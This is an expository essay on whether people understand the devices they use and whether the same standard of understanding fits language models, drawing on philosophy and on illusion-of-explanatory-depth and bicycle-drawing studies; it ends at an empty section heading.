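# Whether people understand the technologies they use, and what that implies for judging understanding in AI systems

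## The argument and the meanings of "understanding" it depends on

People routinely use technologies whose workings they cannot explain. A taxi driver uses a car all day but may have only a vague idea of how the pedals affect the wheels. A mechanic can find and repair the fault when the car will not start. The engineer who designed the car can explain why the engine is laid out as it is and what a different layout would have changed. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, de Jong and De Haro (2025) argue that what counts as enough understanding depends on a person's role and aims. The driver may therefore understand the car well enough to operate it but not well enough to deal with a breakdown.

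Critics of AI systems often object that the systems produce the right words or actions without understanding anything. One reply, the parity argument, is that people also use cars, phones and refrigerators they cannot explain, and nobody thinks less of their understanding for it. On this view, machines deserve credit for understanding by the same standard that ordinary people meet. Opponents answer that a driver's ignorance of how a car works is different from a machine's ignorance.

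The observation that people use technology they don't understand is much older than the dispute about AI. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture of November 1917, Max Weber doubted that science and technology had given everyone in his audience a greater knowledge of the conditions they lived under. He said that a tram passenger who isn't a physicist has "no idea" what sets the tram moving and doesn't need to know. The passenger counts on the tram to behave as it usually does and plans accordingly. Weber thought the same held for money, and offered to bet that even the economists present would each explain differently why it sometimes buys more and sometimes less. He claimed that people in societies without industry knew far more about their own tools.

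According to Weber, modern people lack that knowledge but know or believe that they could find out at any time if they wished. The passenger is sure that no mysterious force moves the tram. Weber gave no evidence for any of this, and "no idea" is probably too strong for most passengers. The parity argument also depends on the claim that the passenger *understands* the tram, but Weber said only that the passenger can do without knowing how it moves.

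The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how one is built and used. Developers first run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model returns a probability for every possible next token, a separate rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers then train the model further on sample instructions with good responses, and on people's preferences between answers. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a separate filter. Finally, a company builds a product around the model, with search,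 other software tools and some stored memory, and feeds the results of each action back in as new text. The weights stay fixed while people use the product. Lin firmly rejects both the picture of a humanlike mind and the slogan "just autocomplete". Lin's objection to the slogan is that the training objective does not fully describe what the finished system does.

### The parity argument and what people conclude from it

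In premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. People use many devices whose workings they cannot explain.
2. We do not, on that account, deny that these people understand the devices.
3. Cases that are alike in the relevant respects deserve the same verdict.
4. A machine that deals competently with a thing, but has no grasp of how the thing works, is like such a person in the relevant respects.

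It follows that the machine's failure to grasp a mechanism is no reason to deny that it understands. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which is easy to leave unstated.

A related argument concerns self-knowledge. Critics object that language models cannot explain themselves, because a model's account of its own answer does not report the computation that produced it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that a person explaining a remark does not report neural activity either. Both explain in terms of content, without access to their own mechanism. This argument also holds models and people to the same standard, but it concerns understanding oneself rather than understanding technology. A model could have exactly as little access to its own workings as a person has, and still understand refrigerators far better or far worse than a person does.

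The conclusions people draw from the comparison vary widely in strength. The strongest is that machines understand in the same way people do. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, an essay from before such models were widely available, comes close to this with its claim that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Whether or not that claim is right, the four premises do not establish it. They remove one reason for denying that machines understand, but they give no reason for affirming it.

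The premises do imply a more modest conclusion, that a lack of mechanistic knowledge is not by itself a reason to deny that a machine understands. A critic can still give other reasons.

The deflationary conclusion is that neither the driver nor the machine understands, and that only their use of things is comparable. Someone who holds this view still thinks like cases should be judged alike, but gives up the claim that people understand the technologies they use. If ignorance of the mechanism disqualifies the machine, it disqualifies the driver too. This view implies that nearly everyone understands very little of what they handle every day.

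Four positions on the argument recur in the literature, and they differ over its premises. Those who would hold machines to the standard people meet accept all four premises, and object to critics who demand of a machine what they don't demand of a driver. Others hold that being able to use a tool is already a way of understanding it. They object to reading the first premise as saying that people lack understanding and get credit anyway, because they think the driver has earned the credit. A third group disputes the second premise. They think understanding belongs to communities, so when we credit the driver we are really crediting a group whose members, including mechanics and engineers, each hold part of the knowledge that all of them rely on. Those who think people understand in a way machines do not dispute the fourth premise. They think the two cases differ, whatever ignorance people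 and machines share.

### Knowing that, knowing how and understanding why

The premises use "understand" as though it had one meaning. It has several, and some near neighbours that cause trouble as well.

Knowing *that* is knowledge of a fact, such as that the car runs on diesel. A person who can play the piano or make a pie, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, knows *how* to do it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that the two are distinct and that a skill does not reduce to a stock of known facts, and this became the received view. English uses "knows how" for more than skills. "She knows how to drive" describes a skill, while "she knows how the car works" describes a grasp of the machinery, which the taxi driver may well lack.

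Understanding *why* means grasping the reason something happened or is so, as in "I understand why my car won't start." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes this from understanding *that* something is so, as in "I understand that we are meeting at two", which is often little more than knowing it. It also distinguishes it from objectual understanding, the grasp of a whole subject or thing, as in "I understand my car."

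In *Knowledge and understanding*, Duncan Pritchard (2014) argues that people can know the cause of something without understanding it, and can understand it without knowing the cause. In his best-known example, published in 2009, faulty wiring burns down a house, and a parent who understands this tells a young son that the wiring was the cause. The boy believes it, has it from a reliable source, and could repeat it to a teacher. So he knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and to that extent he knows why it burned down. But he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down.

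People outside philosophy also seem to distinguish knowing why something is so from understanding why. In the first experiment of *Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015), 142 adults read about a man called Richard. In one version, someone had told Richard that general relativity explains certain oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he could not answer any follow-up questions. In another, he knew a great deal about both Mercury and relativity but had never heard of the connection. Participants then rated either the statement that Richard *knows* why the orbit has these oddities or the statement that he *understands* why. Both statements got low ratings when he had never heard of the connection. Ratings were higher when he had merely been told of it, and higher for "knows" than for "understands". Wilkenfeld and colleagues favour the explanation that we use "understands"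 to identify people worth consulting, which would exclude someone who has only memorised one sentence.

Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, accepts the example but draws a different conclusion. If the boy merely says yes to the sentence, as a parrot might repeat it, he does not understand, and it is doubtful that he even knows. But if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands a great deal more. Grimm's own eyes water when he chops onions, and he thinks he understands that the onions are the cause. A chemist could name the sulfur compounds that chopping releases, and could therefore say what would happen with another vegetable containing the same compounds, or with an onion that lacked them. The chemist can answer more of these what-if questions, which Grimm considers a difference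 of degree. He adds in a footnote that if understanding required the chemistry, one could equally insist on basic physics, and then much of the understanding we ordinarily take ourselves to have would disappear. That is a serious problem for anyone tempted by the deflationary conclusion.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds the idea of degrees into a formal logic. A child who explains that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding in a classroom and fail to count in an astrophysics seminar, though nothing about the child has changed. The standard has moved. Wei writes $U_i^{n}\varphi$ for "person $i$ meets the $n$th standard for understanding why $\varphi$". Whoever meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every one of them:

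$$U_i^{\omega}\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \bigwedge_{n\geq 1} U_i^{n}\varphi$$

Level 1 requires only that the person has an explanation, which Wei treats as equivalent to knowing why. Level 2, meant to capture everyday understanding, also requires an explanation of why that explanation explains. Pritchard's boy would reach only level 1, because he has an explanation, "the wiring", but cannot say how wiring makes a fire. On this scale, much of the disagreement between Pritchard and Grimm is about where "understands" begins to apply.

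The boy is in some ways a better comparison for a language model than the driver is. A current model, asked how a refrigerator works, will describe the compressor, the refrigerant and the evaporator more fully than most owners could. The usual doubt is that the model, like the boy, is repeating words from a good source without understanding them. This somewhat weakens the parity argument, because the model can explain a refrigerator without ever having used one, which is the reverse of the driver's position with the car.

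### What a thing is for and how it works

The distinction that matters most for the parity argument comes from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*. An alarm clock beeps. One can explain this by saying that a circuit between a power source and a buzzer has closed, or by saying that the clock beeps to wake its sleeping owner. Mechanistic understanding draws on parts, processes and immediate causes, and functional understanding on functions, goals and purposes. For a device, functional understanding comes to a grasp of what the thing is for and what operating it will bring about. Mechanistic understanding is a grasp of how its parts and processes produce what it does. (Lin also speaks of functional understanding in language models, but means competence at tasks as opposed to a humanlike mind, which is another contrast altogether.)

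Functional understanding can let a person predict what a device will do without knowing how it works. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagines coming across a novel object and classing it as an alarm clock. He can then predict that if he presses certain buttons, it will make a loud noise some hours later. He needs no physics for this, but he does assume that the object is designed as an alarm clock and that it is in working order. If the clock breaks, the second assumption is false, and a person who knows only what the clock is for has little basis for predicting what it will do.

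The two ways of explaining also lead people to different expectations. In an experiment that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe, participants read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckles are caused by a particular gene and attract the butterflies that pollinate it. The experimenters asked why narps have speckles, without specifying which kind of answer they wanted. They then asked whether other features of the speckles, such as high contrast, would appear in other plants. Participants who had answered in terms of the butterflies were more inclined than the others to expect those features in another plant that attracts butterflies, and less inclined to expect them in another plant with the same gene.

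Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are confident only that the mechanic and the driver understand different things, not that they have different kinds of understanding. Statistics and geometry, similarly, are different things to know but don't require two kinds of knowing. They offer two tentative arguments for the stronger view that the relation between mind and world also differs. The first is that someone who knows what the clock is for can judge, from the point of view of a user or designer, whether it did its job well, while a closed circuit is simply a fact. That person needs to grasp this point of view but not share it, which may matter for machines that have no use for an alarm clock. The second is that functional understanding requires less knowledge of causes. A person can be fully satisfied that the clock beeps to wake its owner without ever learning whether the insides are electronic or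 pneumatic, but a mechanistic explanation has to get the actual insides right.

The premise that we do not deny people understanding is true of functional understanding but false of mechanistic understanding. We accept that a driver has functional understanding of a car, but we readily deny that the driver has mechanistic understanding. Many drivers would agree after trying to explain a gearbox, though perhaps not before, because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain the way things work (psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth). The argument can therefore extend only functional understanding to machines, and only to machines that have it. A critic who says that a language model lacks mechanistic understanding of a car is treating the model no worse than the driver. The critic becomes unfair if they go on to conclude that the model, but not the driver, understands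 nothing about cars.

That still leaves open which respects matter when we ask whether two cases are alike. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, approach this by asking why people have the concept of understanding, and answer that it helps us find out whom to trust and learn from. An airline passenger cannot check how a pilot performs in every kind of weather, and a record of easy flights would not show how the pilot handles hard ones. The passenger cares about competence that holds up when conditions change, and signs of understanding are a shortcut to judging that. Queloz and Beckmann still distinguish competence, which concerns what someone succeeds in doing, from understanding, which concerns how the mind behind it is organised. Brittleness, meaning erratic failure as soon as a situation stops being routine, counts as evidence against understanding.

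If they are right, the comparison between driver and machine should depend less on whether either can recite the mechanism than on how each handles the unexpected, and it should also depend on what we want from them. Passengers trust a taxi driver to get them through a snowstorm, for example, but few would ask the driver to teach them how a gearbox works.

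## What people know about the devices they use

The parity argument starts from the claim that people use many devices whose workings they cannot explain. Weber offered no evidence for it, but psychologists have since collected some. In most of their experiments, people rate how well they understand something like a zipper, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again. A few researchers have instead tested what people know, which is better evidence for the claim because people can misjudge their own understanding in either direction.

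### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, which reports the experiments that most later work copies. Gaviria and Corredor's *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) and Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) describe the procedure as follows.

1. They learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
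2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, saying how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism that required understanding it.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

After each of the last three steps, participants again rated how much they had known at the beginning. A lower rating meant that they now thought their first rating had been too high. Ratings fell each time, and according to Ylikoski many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Psychologists use this drop to measure the illusion of explanatory depth.

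Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate of the size of the drop, which other researchers calculated from two of the original studies. The estimate is a Cohen's $d$ of 0.49, where

$$d = \frac{\text{average before} - \text{average after}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

So the average rating fell by about half the typical spread between people's ratings. If the ratings varied as much as they have in later experiments, the drop was between 0.6 and 1 point on the seven-point scale, much smaller than a fall from claiming expertise to admitting total ignorance.

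Keil later wrote, in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010), that people explaining cylinder locks, flush toilets and bicycles may produce only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly. He doesn't say how many people did this badly, but his description bears more directly on the parity argument than the ratings do, because the argument's premise is about what people can explain, not how highly they rate themselves.

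Rozenblit and Keil also found that people judged fairly accurately how well they knew facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. This suggests that the illusion is not just ordinary overconfidence, which should appear for every kind of knowledge. However, in a later doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Ethan Meyers found the illusion for familiar film plots but not for common procedures. The result for procedures matters more here, because people seem to have a good idea of what they know how to do and a worse idea of whether they could explain how a device works.

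Ylikoski lists four possible reasons, given by Rozenblit and Keil, why people so easily misjudge their understanding of mechanisms. When the object is in front of them, people may mistake what they can see in it for what they already know. They may know what a part does, for example that brakes stop a car, and assume they also know how the brake lines and pads do it. It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete, so people have no clear way to test themselves. And they rarely explain devices to anyone, so they have few past failures to learn from.

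### How much of the drop comes from explaining

The usual interpretation is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers when they fail to explain how one works. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by modifying the procedure. Participants recruited online rated how well they understood six items, explained one, and then rated all six again.

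In the first experiment, 240 people rated how well they understood a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch, and tried to explain how one of them worked. After the explanation, their average rating for that device fell from 3.99 to 3.60. Their average for the five devices they had not explained also fell, from 3.99 to 3.45.

Two further experiments each added a control group who typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. One used the same six devices. The other used two of the devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two political topics (immigration and trade with China). Ratings fell in the control groups too.

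| Experiment by Meyers and colleagues | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six devices: the one explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Six devices: the other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Six devices: control group | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Mixed items: the one explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Mixed items: the other five | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Mixed items: control group | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

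After subtracting the control group's drop, explaining a device lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it by only 0.17 of a point in the experiment with six devices. For the mixed items, the figure was 0.06. The 0.17 difference was barely statistically significant, on a one-tailed test (p = .046). Dropouts may also have affected the results, because fewer people finished in the groups that had to write an explanation. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests some kinds of people were more likely to quit.

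Meyers and colleagues suggest that ratings fall even when nobody has explained anything because a second judgement gives people time to reconsider. People also tend to give higher answers the first time they rate something, and some may take a repeated question as a hint that they exaggerated. Earlier studies with control groups mostly found no such drop, but their designs were different enough that the comparison is only weak evidence.

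The thesis partly supports the original interpretation. Meyers used ChatGPT to grade the explanations people wrote. For items they explained, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding more when the explanation was worse than their first rating had implied. For items they hadn't explained, the drop showed no such relation. Meyers concludes that a failed explanation shows people gaps in their knowledge of that particular thing and also makes them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things.

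Some of the drop might also be regression to the mean. Ratings are noisy, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time, even if they have learned nothing about themselves in between. Suppose a group's average is $\mu$ on both occasions, the spread of ratings stays the same, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of $r$. Then for people whose first rating was $x$,

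$$\text{average second rating} = \mu + r\,(x-\mu)$$

If the average rating is 4 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.7, people who first answered 6 will average 5.4 the second time, and people who first answered 2 will average 2.6. These changes cancel out over the whole group, so regression to the mean can't explain the fall in everyone's average rating that the table reports. Regression becomes a serious problem when researchers select people who rated themselves highly, or ask for explanations only of items with high ratings. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions regression in connection with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that most non-experts overestimate their abilities, and notes that how much regression contributes to that effect is still disputed.

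### "How does it work?" and "How do I work it?"

A more basic doubt about the first ratings is that people may be answering a different question. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker wants to know what to press, and an explanation of short-range radio would not help. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, use this example to suggest that people who rate their understanding of a device are partly rating their functional understanding of it.

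In one study, 329 undergraduates rated how well they understood how each of 41 devices works, on a scale from 1 to 7. The devices included a car, a stapler, a kite and an air fryer. Half of the students saw a picture of each device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with the bonnet up or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 among students who saw whole devices and 4.22 among those who saw the parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and almost the same for the other, a spray bottle.

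That is a large gap for a change of picture, but its cause is uncertain. The pictures of the parts may have made students think about mechanisms. They may also have shown students components they didn't recognise, which would make a lower rating a sensible response to new evidence.

So Zemla and Corral ran another experiment, with 381 students and no pictures. One group answered a true-or-false question about what something is for alongside each rating, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another group answered questions about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the questions concerned the 41 devices. The average rating was 4.84 in the mechanism group, 5.10 in the function group, and 5.11 in a control group with no questions. The similarity of the last two averages suggests that people think of function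 by default, though Zemla and Corral warn against reading much into the absence of a difference.

This effect is less than a quarter of the size of the one with pictures, and it has a competing explanation. The questions about mechanisms were harder and may just have lowered people's confidence. Meyers and colleagues found that struggling with one topic lowered ratings on unrelated ones, which makes this explanation more plausible. But Zemla and Corral point out that ratings tended to fall most for the same devices with pictures as with questions, which a general loss of confidence wouldn't predict. The correlation was 0.32, and the two experiments used different students, so this is fairly weak evidence.

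The ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole illusion. Rozenblit and Keil showed participants a detailed explanation of a mechanism before the first rating, so they should have known what the question meant, and their ratings still dropped. Ratings also drop for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates. Rozenblit and Keil found a somewhat larger drop for devices than for natural phenomena, but the difference fell just short of significance, and they concluded that confusing function with mechanism was a small factor. Wording does matter, though. In another experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, people gave lower first ratings when asked how the *parts* of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when asked how the pen works, and their ratings then dropped less.

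This makes the high ratings seem more reasonable. A student who rates their understanding of a stapler 6 out of 7 may be right about the kind of understanding they had in mind, but the rating doesn't show that they could explain how a stapler works.

### Who overestimates most

Research hasn't consistently identified who is most prone to the illusion. Studies have found it in children, adult novices and experts. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works. If that holds generally, education does less to remove the illusion than to change which topics it affects.

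Gaviria and Corredor thought people might overestimate their understanding most when they feel they *ought* to know about a topic and have little mental capacity left to check themselves. They tested 262 students in Colombia on the causes of events in the country's history. While first rating their understanding, some students also had to work under time pressure and remember patterns of dots and strings of syllables. Neither the social desirability of a topic nor the extra load directly affected how much students overestimated their understanding. In analyses the researchers had not planned, students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated more, and more analytical students overestimated less. The topics were all historical, so these findings may not apply to devices.

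The cognitive reflection test, a common measure of analytical thinking, consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, how much are the crackers? Many people answer 50 cents, but the correct answer is 25 cents. Zemla and Corral gave this test to all their students. In the experiment with pictures, high scorers rated their understanding of devices lower than other students did. In the experiment with true-or-false questions, the scores made no detectable difference.

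### Measured knowledge of the bicycle

People's ratings of their own knowledge do not measure what they know. The best direct evidence comes from *The science of cycology*, a study by University of Liverpool psychologist Rebecca Lawson (2006). Participants received a partial sketch of a bicycle and drew in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. They then answered three multiple-choice questions by picking which of four pictures showed the usual position of the frame, the pedals or the chain. They also rated their knowledge of how bicycles work before and after these tasks.

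Lawson chose the bicycle because it is familiar and almost all its parts are visible. She counted only three kinds of error, each of which would seriously impair how the bicycle works. Participants didn't have to explain the gears or why a moving bicycle stays upright.

- Some people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back wheel. The front wheel has to turn for the rider to steer, and a rigid bar between the wheels would prevent that.
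- Some left out the pedals or put them in the wrong place. Pedals that don't connect to the chain can't drive it, and pedals on the hub of a wheel leave the chain with nothing to do.
- Some failed to run the chain around the pedals and the back wheel. Most of them looped it around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

Lawson tested 81 people who were not cycling experts, mostly prospective psychology students and their parents at a university open day. Lawson first gave another 94 people from the same population a strong hint that their drawing ability didn't matter and that they should think about what the pedals and chain do. The third group was 68 cycling experts, many from a cycling campaign and a cycling club. The table gives the percentage of each group that made each error, first in the drawing and then in the multiple-choice questions.

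| Group | At least one error | Chain | Frame | Pedals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 44 / 40 | 36 / 28 | 12 / 26 | 7 / 4 |
| Non-experts with hint | 60 / 55 | 50 / 43 | 23 / 46 | 11 / 5 |
| Cycling experts | 9 / 13 | 6 / 9 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 1 |

The multiple-choice questions test what people know without depending on their drawing skill or a scorer's judgment. People still made nearly as many errors on them as in their drawings. They made more errors about the frame, and Lawson explains why in an informal account written before the paper. Many people were so unsure about the frame that they left it out of their drawings, which Lawson did not count as an error. The drawings therefore understate how many people didn't know. The multiple-choice results probably do too, since someone guessing blindly among four pictures will be right a quarter of the time.

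Surprisingly, the people with the hint did worse. Lawson attributes this largely to the larger proportion of women in that group. Among non-experts, men made only about a third as many errors as women. Lawson found no convincing explanation for this difference, and informal tests with rowing boats and cranes showed no clear difference between the sexes. The difference means that the overall error rate depends heavily on the sample, so neither 44% nor 60% is a good estimate for the general population.

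The task tests more than memory, because the position of the chain determines whether a bicycle works. Someone who understood that the pedals pull the chain, and the chain turns the back wheel, could work out where the chain goes without remembering it. The hint invited people to do that, and it didn't help. People generally have poor memories for the look of common objects. In an older experiment that Zemla and Corral mention, fewer than half of the participants could pick out the real US penny from fifteen drawings. Those participants couldn't have worked out which way Lincoln faces, because it has no effect on what a penny can do.

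Memory still accounts for some of the errors. Lawson also tested 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view. Only 16% made an error in the drawing and 12% in the multiple-choice questions, about as few as the experts. Some may have copied the parts without understanding what the parts did. But the result fits the suggestion that people don't store this kind of information because they can look when they need it. It also gives some support to Weber's remark that modern people could find out how things work if they wished, at least for devices with visible working parts, unlike a phone, where looking would not help much.

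The bicycle study also shows that a small drop in people's ratings of their own knowledge doesn't mean the gaps in it are small. The 81 non-experts rated their knowledge at 4.6 out of 7 before the tasks and 4.5 afterwards, even though 44% of them had just drawn a bicycle with a serious fault. Nobody had told them their answers were wrong. People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, but the correlation was moderate at best, between 0.29 and 0.48 depending on the group and when they gave the rating.

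### Gaps in knowledge alongside competent use

Another part of the premise is that people *use* the devices they cannot explain, which none of these studies tested. Lawson did not watch anyone ride a bicycle, and Zemla and Corral did not ask their students to use a stapler. It is safe to assume that people can use most household devices competently. For bicycles, there is some evidence from questionnaires, in which 97% of the participants who rarely or never cycled said they had learned how to. Lawson notes that riders need to know that pushing the top pedal forward and down moves the bicycle forward, but not how it does so.

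Thirty of the non-experts in the study cycled at least once a month, but Lawson reports that their results were similar to the rest, which suggests that using a device doesn't teach people its mechanism. The seven experts who cycled less than once a week also did about as well as the other experts, so experts can't have known more only because they rode more. They may have learned from repairing bicycles, but people who ride a lot also tend to do their own repairs, and Lawson did not have enough data to separate the effects of riding and repairing.

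Lawson tested a few hundred people in Britain on one device, and wanted others to extend the tests to more objects. The gaps in people's understanding are unlikely to be smaller for devices with hidden parts. Ylikoski gives the example of a personal computer, which most people use without understanding its internal workings at all, although they all understand something about it.

Many people can therefore operate a device competently without knowing even roughly how its parts make it work, which is the premise the parity argument needs. One woman in Lawson's study who cycled most days drew a bicycle with a chain around both wheels and a frame that would have made it impossible to steer.

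## The view that machines should be held to the standard people meet

Many of Lawson's non-experts could not say where a bicycle's chain goes, yet nobody would conclude that they don't understand bicycles at all. People who want a single standard ask why critics should judge a machine more harshly. Their case is strongest as a rule about evidence. Evidence that would convince us that a person understands a device should also convince us that a machine does, and if we overlook a gap in a person's knowledge, we should overlook the same gap in a machine's. A critic can add a requirement, such as a grasp of the mechanism, but has to explain why it matters and apply it to people too.

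The rule also forbids excusing a machine that fails at something nearly every user can do. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* says that deep learning systems now form internal representations, come up with new variables and can learn almost any task, and it asks on what basis we can go on denying that they understand. That is a fair question, but critics may have an answer, since the rule leaves them free to name some other difference between machines and people.

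### An inflated picture of people

Critics often compare machines with an idealized person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and says it combines two mistakes. The first is to define a mental ability by the way humans happen to show it, as if only animals that navigate by sight could have mental maps, when bats might build theirs from echoes. The second is to exaggerate how well humans do. Buckner blames the exaggeration on introspection and cultural tradition, which lead us to believe that we reason dispassionately, know our own motives and need little help from our surroundings.

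He borrows the diagnosis from animal psychology. Some researchers tested humans in a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then compared the results as if the conditions didn't matter.

One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that neural networks need too much training data. ImageNet, a standard collection for training networks to label pictures, contains 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. The Go program AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million matches against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Critics say people can learn a new category from a single example, but Buckner replies that these critics have miscounted the examples people learn from.

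1. An infant plays with a new toy for ten minutes, which common sense counts as one example.
2. The infant sees the toy from many angles, and each view can train the brain separately. Research on motion pictures suggests that human vision takes in ten to twelve images per second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes.
3. Even briefer glimpses may count. Exposures as short as a millisecond can influence how people categorise things without their noticing.
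4. The brain replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, sometimes for months or years. It can also make up new ones. Recordings from the brains of sleeping rats show them exploring routes through a maze that they never took when awake.
5. A fair count might therefore be tens of thousands of examples.

This count is very rough, and Buckner admits that it is hard to decide what to count. Thousands of views of one toy also vary much less than thousands of pictures of different toys. ImageNet averages about 700 images per category, so by this count the infant sees more images per category than the network does, but they all show the same object. In Buckner's favour, networks improve when they train on successive video frames, which also show the same things from slightly different angles. I'd be cautious about the total, but it is clearly more than one.

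Critics also point out that adults can learn to recognise and draw a new handwritten character after seeing it once. Buckner answers that these adults have spent years reading and writing other characters, so the fair comparison is with a network that has had similar practice.

Some critics say that deep networks don't do "real" learning, a term they reserve for learners who can derive what they have learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student does in a proof. Buckner points out that by this standard children don't really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects. A critic who says that people understand a refrigerator only if they can explain its mechanism makes much the same mistake. Buckner also warns that words like "real" and "genuine" allow critics to raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

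He acknowledges that his rebuttals are limited in scope. He does not claim to establish that networks are deeply similar to human minds, and he sets aside both language and the charge that networks cannot tell causes from correlations. He expects the same bias to affect those debates, but he doesn't settle them. The question about causes matters here because mechanistic understanding of a device requires a grasp of them.

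### Failures with side causes and successes by unfamiliar means

Critics can misjudge the machine as well as the person. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two ways they misjudge machines, both of which depend on the difference between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or may be competent but fail because of panic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the example of a child who misunderstands the experimenter's wording and so fails a test of whether she grasps that others can have false beliefs.

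Millière and Rathkopf call the first bias auxiliary oversight, which means reading a failure as incompetence when some side condition may have caused it. For example, researchers who want to know whether a language model is sensitive to English grammar can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. Or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability to. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that the second often gave better results. Answering questions about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it while still being sensitive to grammar.

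Some comparisons put the machine at a disadvantage. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

This kind of defence can go too far, because a defender could blame any failure on some extra demand of the task. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the extra demand makes performance worse and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. The second requirement is hard to apply. In one dispute, models solved puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by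 analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without tools. Whether counting is separate from the ability being tested depends on what the puzzles were meant to test.

A side condition can also be inside the machine. Researchers have found small networks that contain a general method for modular addition (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) but still give wrong answers because memorised answers interfere with it. Millière and Rathkopf count such a network as competent, since researchers can isolate the working method. Someone who has to rely on the network may not care that the method is there, because competence that something else keeps suppressing is not much use to them. Queloz and Beckmann's airline passenger, for example, wants a pilot whose competence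 shows up in bad weather.

The second bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a machine's success because the machine achieved it in an unfamiliar way. They imagine a language model that has learned a general procedure for addition different from the one people use. If the procedure works for new numbers, they think, the model can add. They see an actual case in linguistics, where some researchers deny that models have real competence in syntax because the models are statistical predictors. Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences internally, though perhaps not through the computations linguistic theories propose.

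One objection is that human thought is the natural standard for models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with human thought. They reject only the requirement that models do things the human way, since researchers should test whether that matters rather than assume it by definition.

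They propose testing people and models under matched conditions, then supplementing these behavioural tests with studies of what happens inside the network. If a model fails, researchers can look for a working mechanism that something else is blocking. If it succeeds, they can check whether it uses a general method or a shortcut. These internal studies can also mislead, because researchers can find a pattern in a large network that contributes little to what the network does.

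### Understanding by degrees

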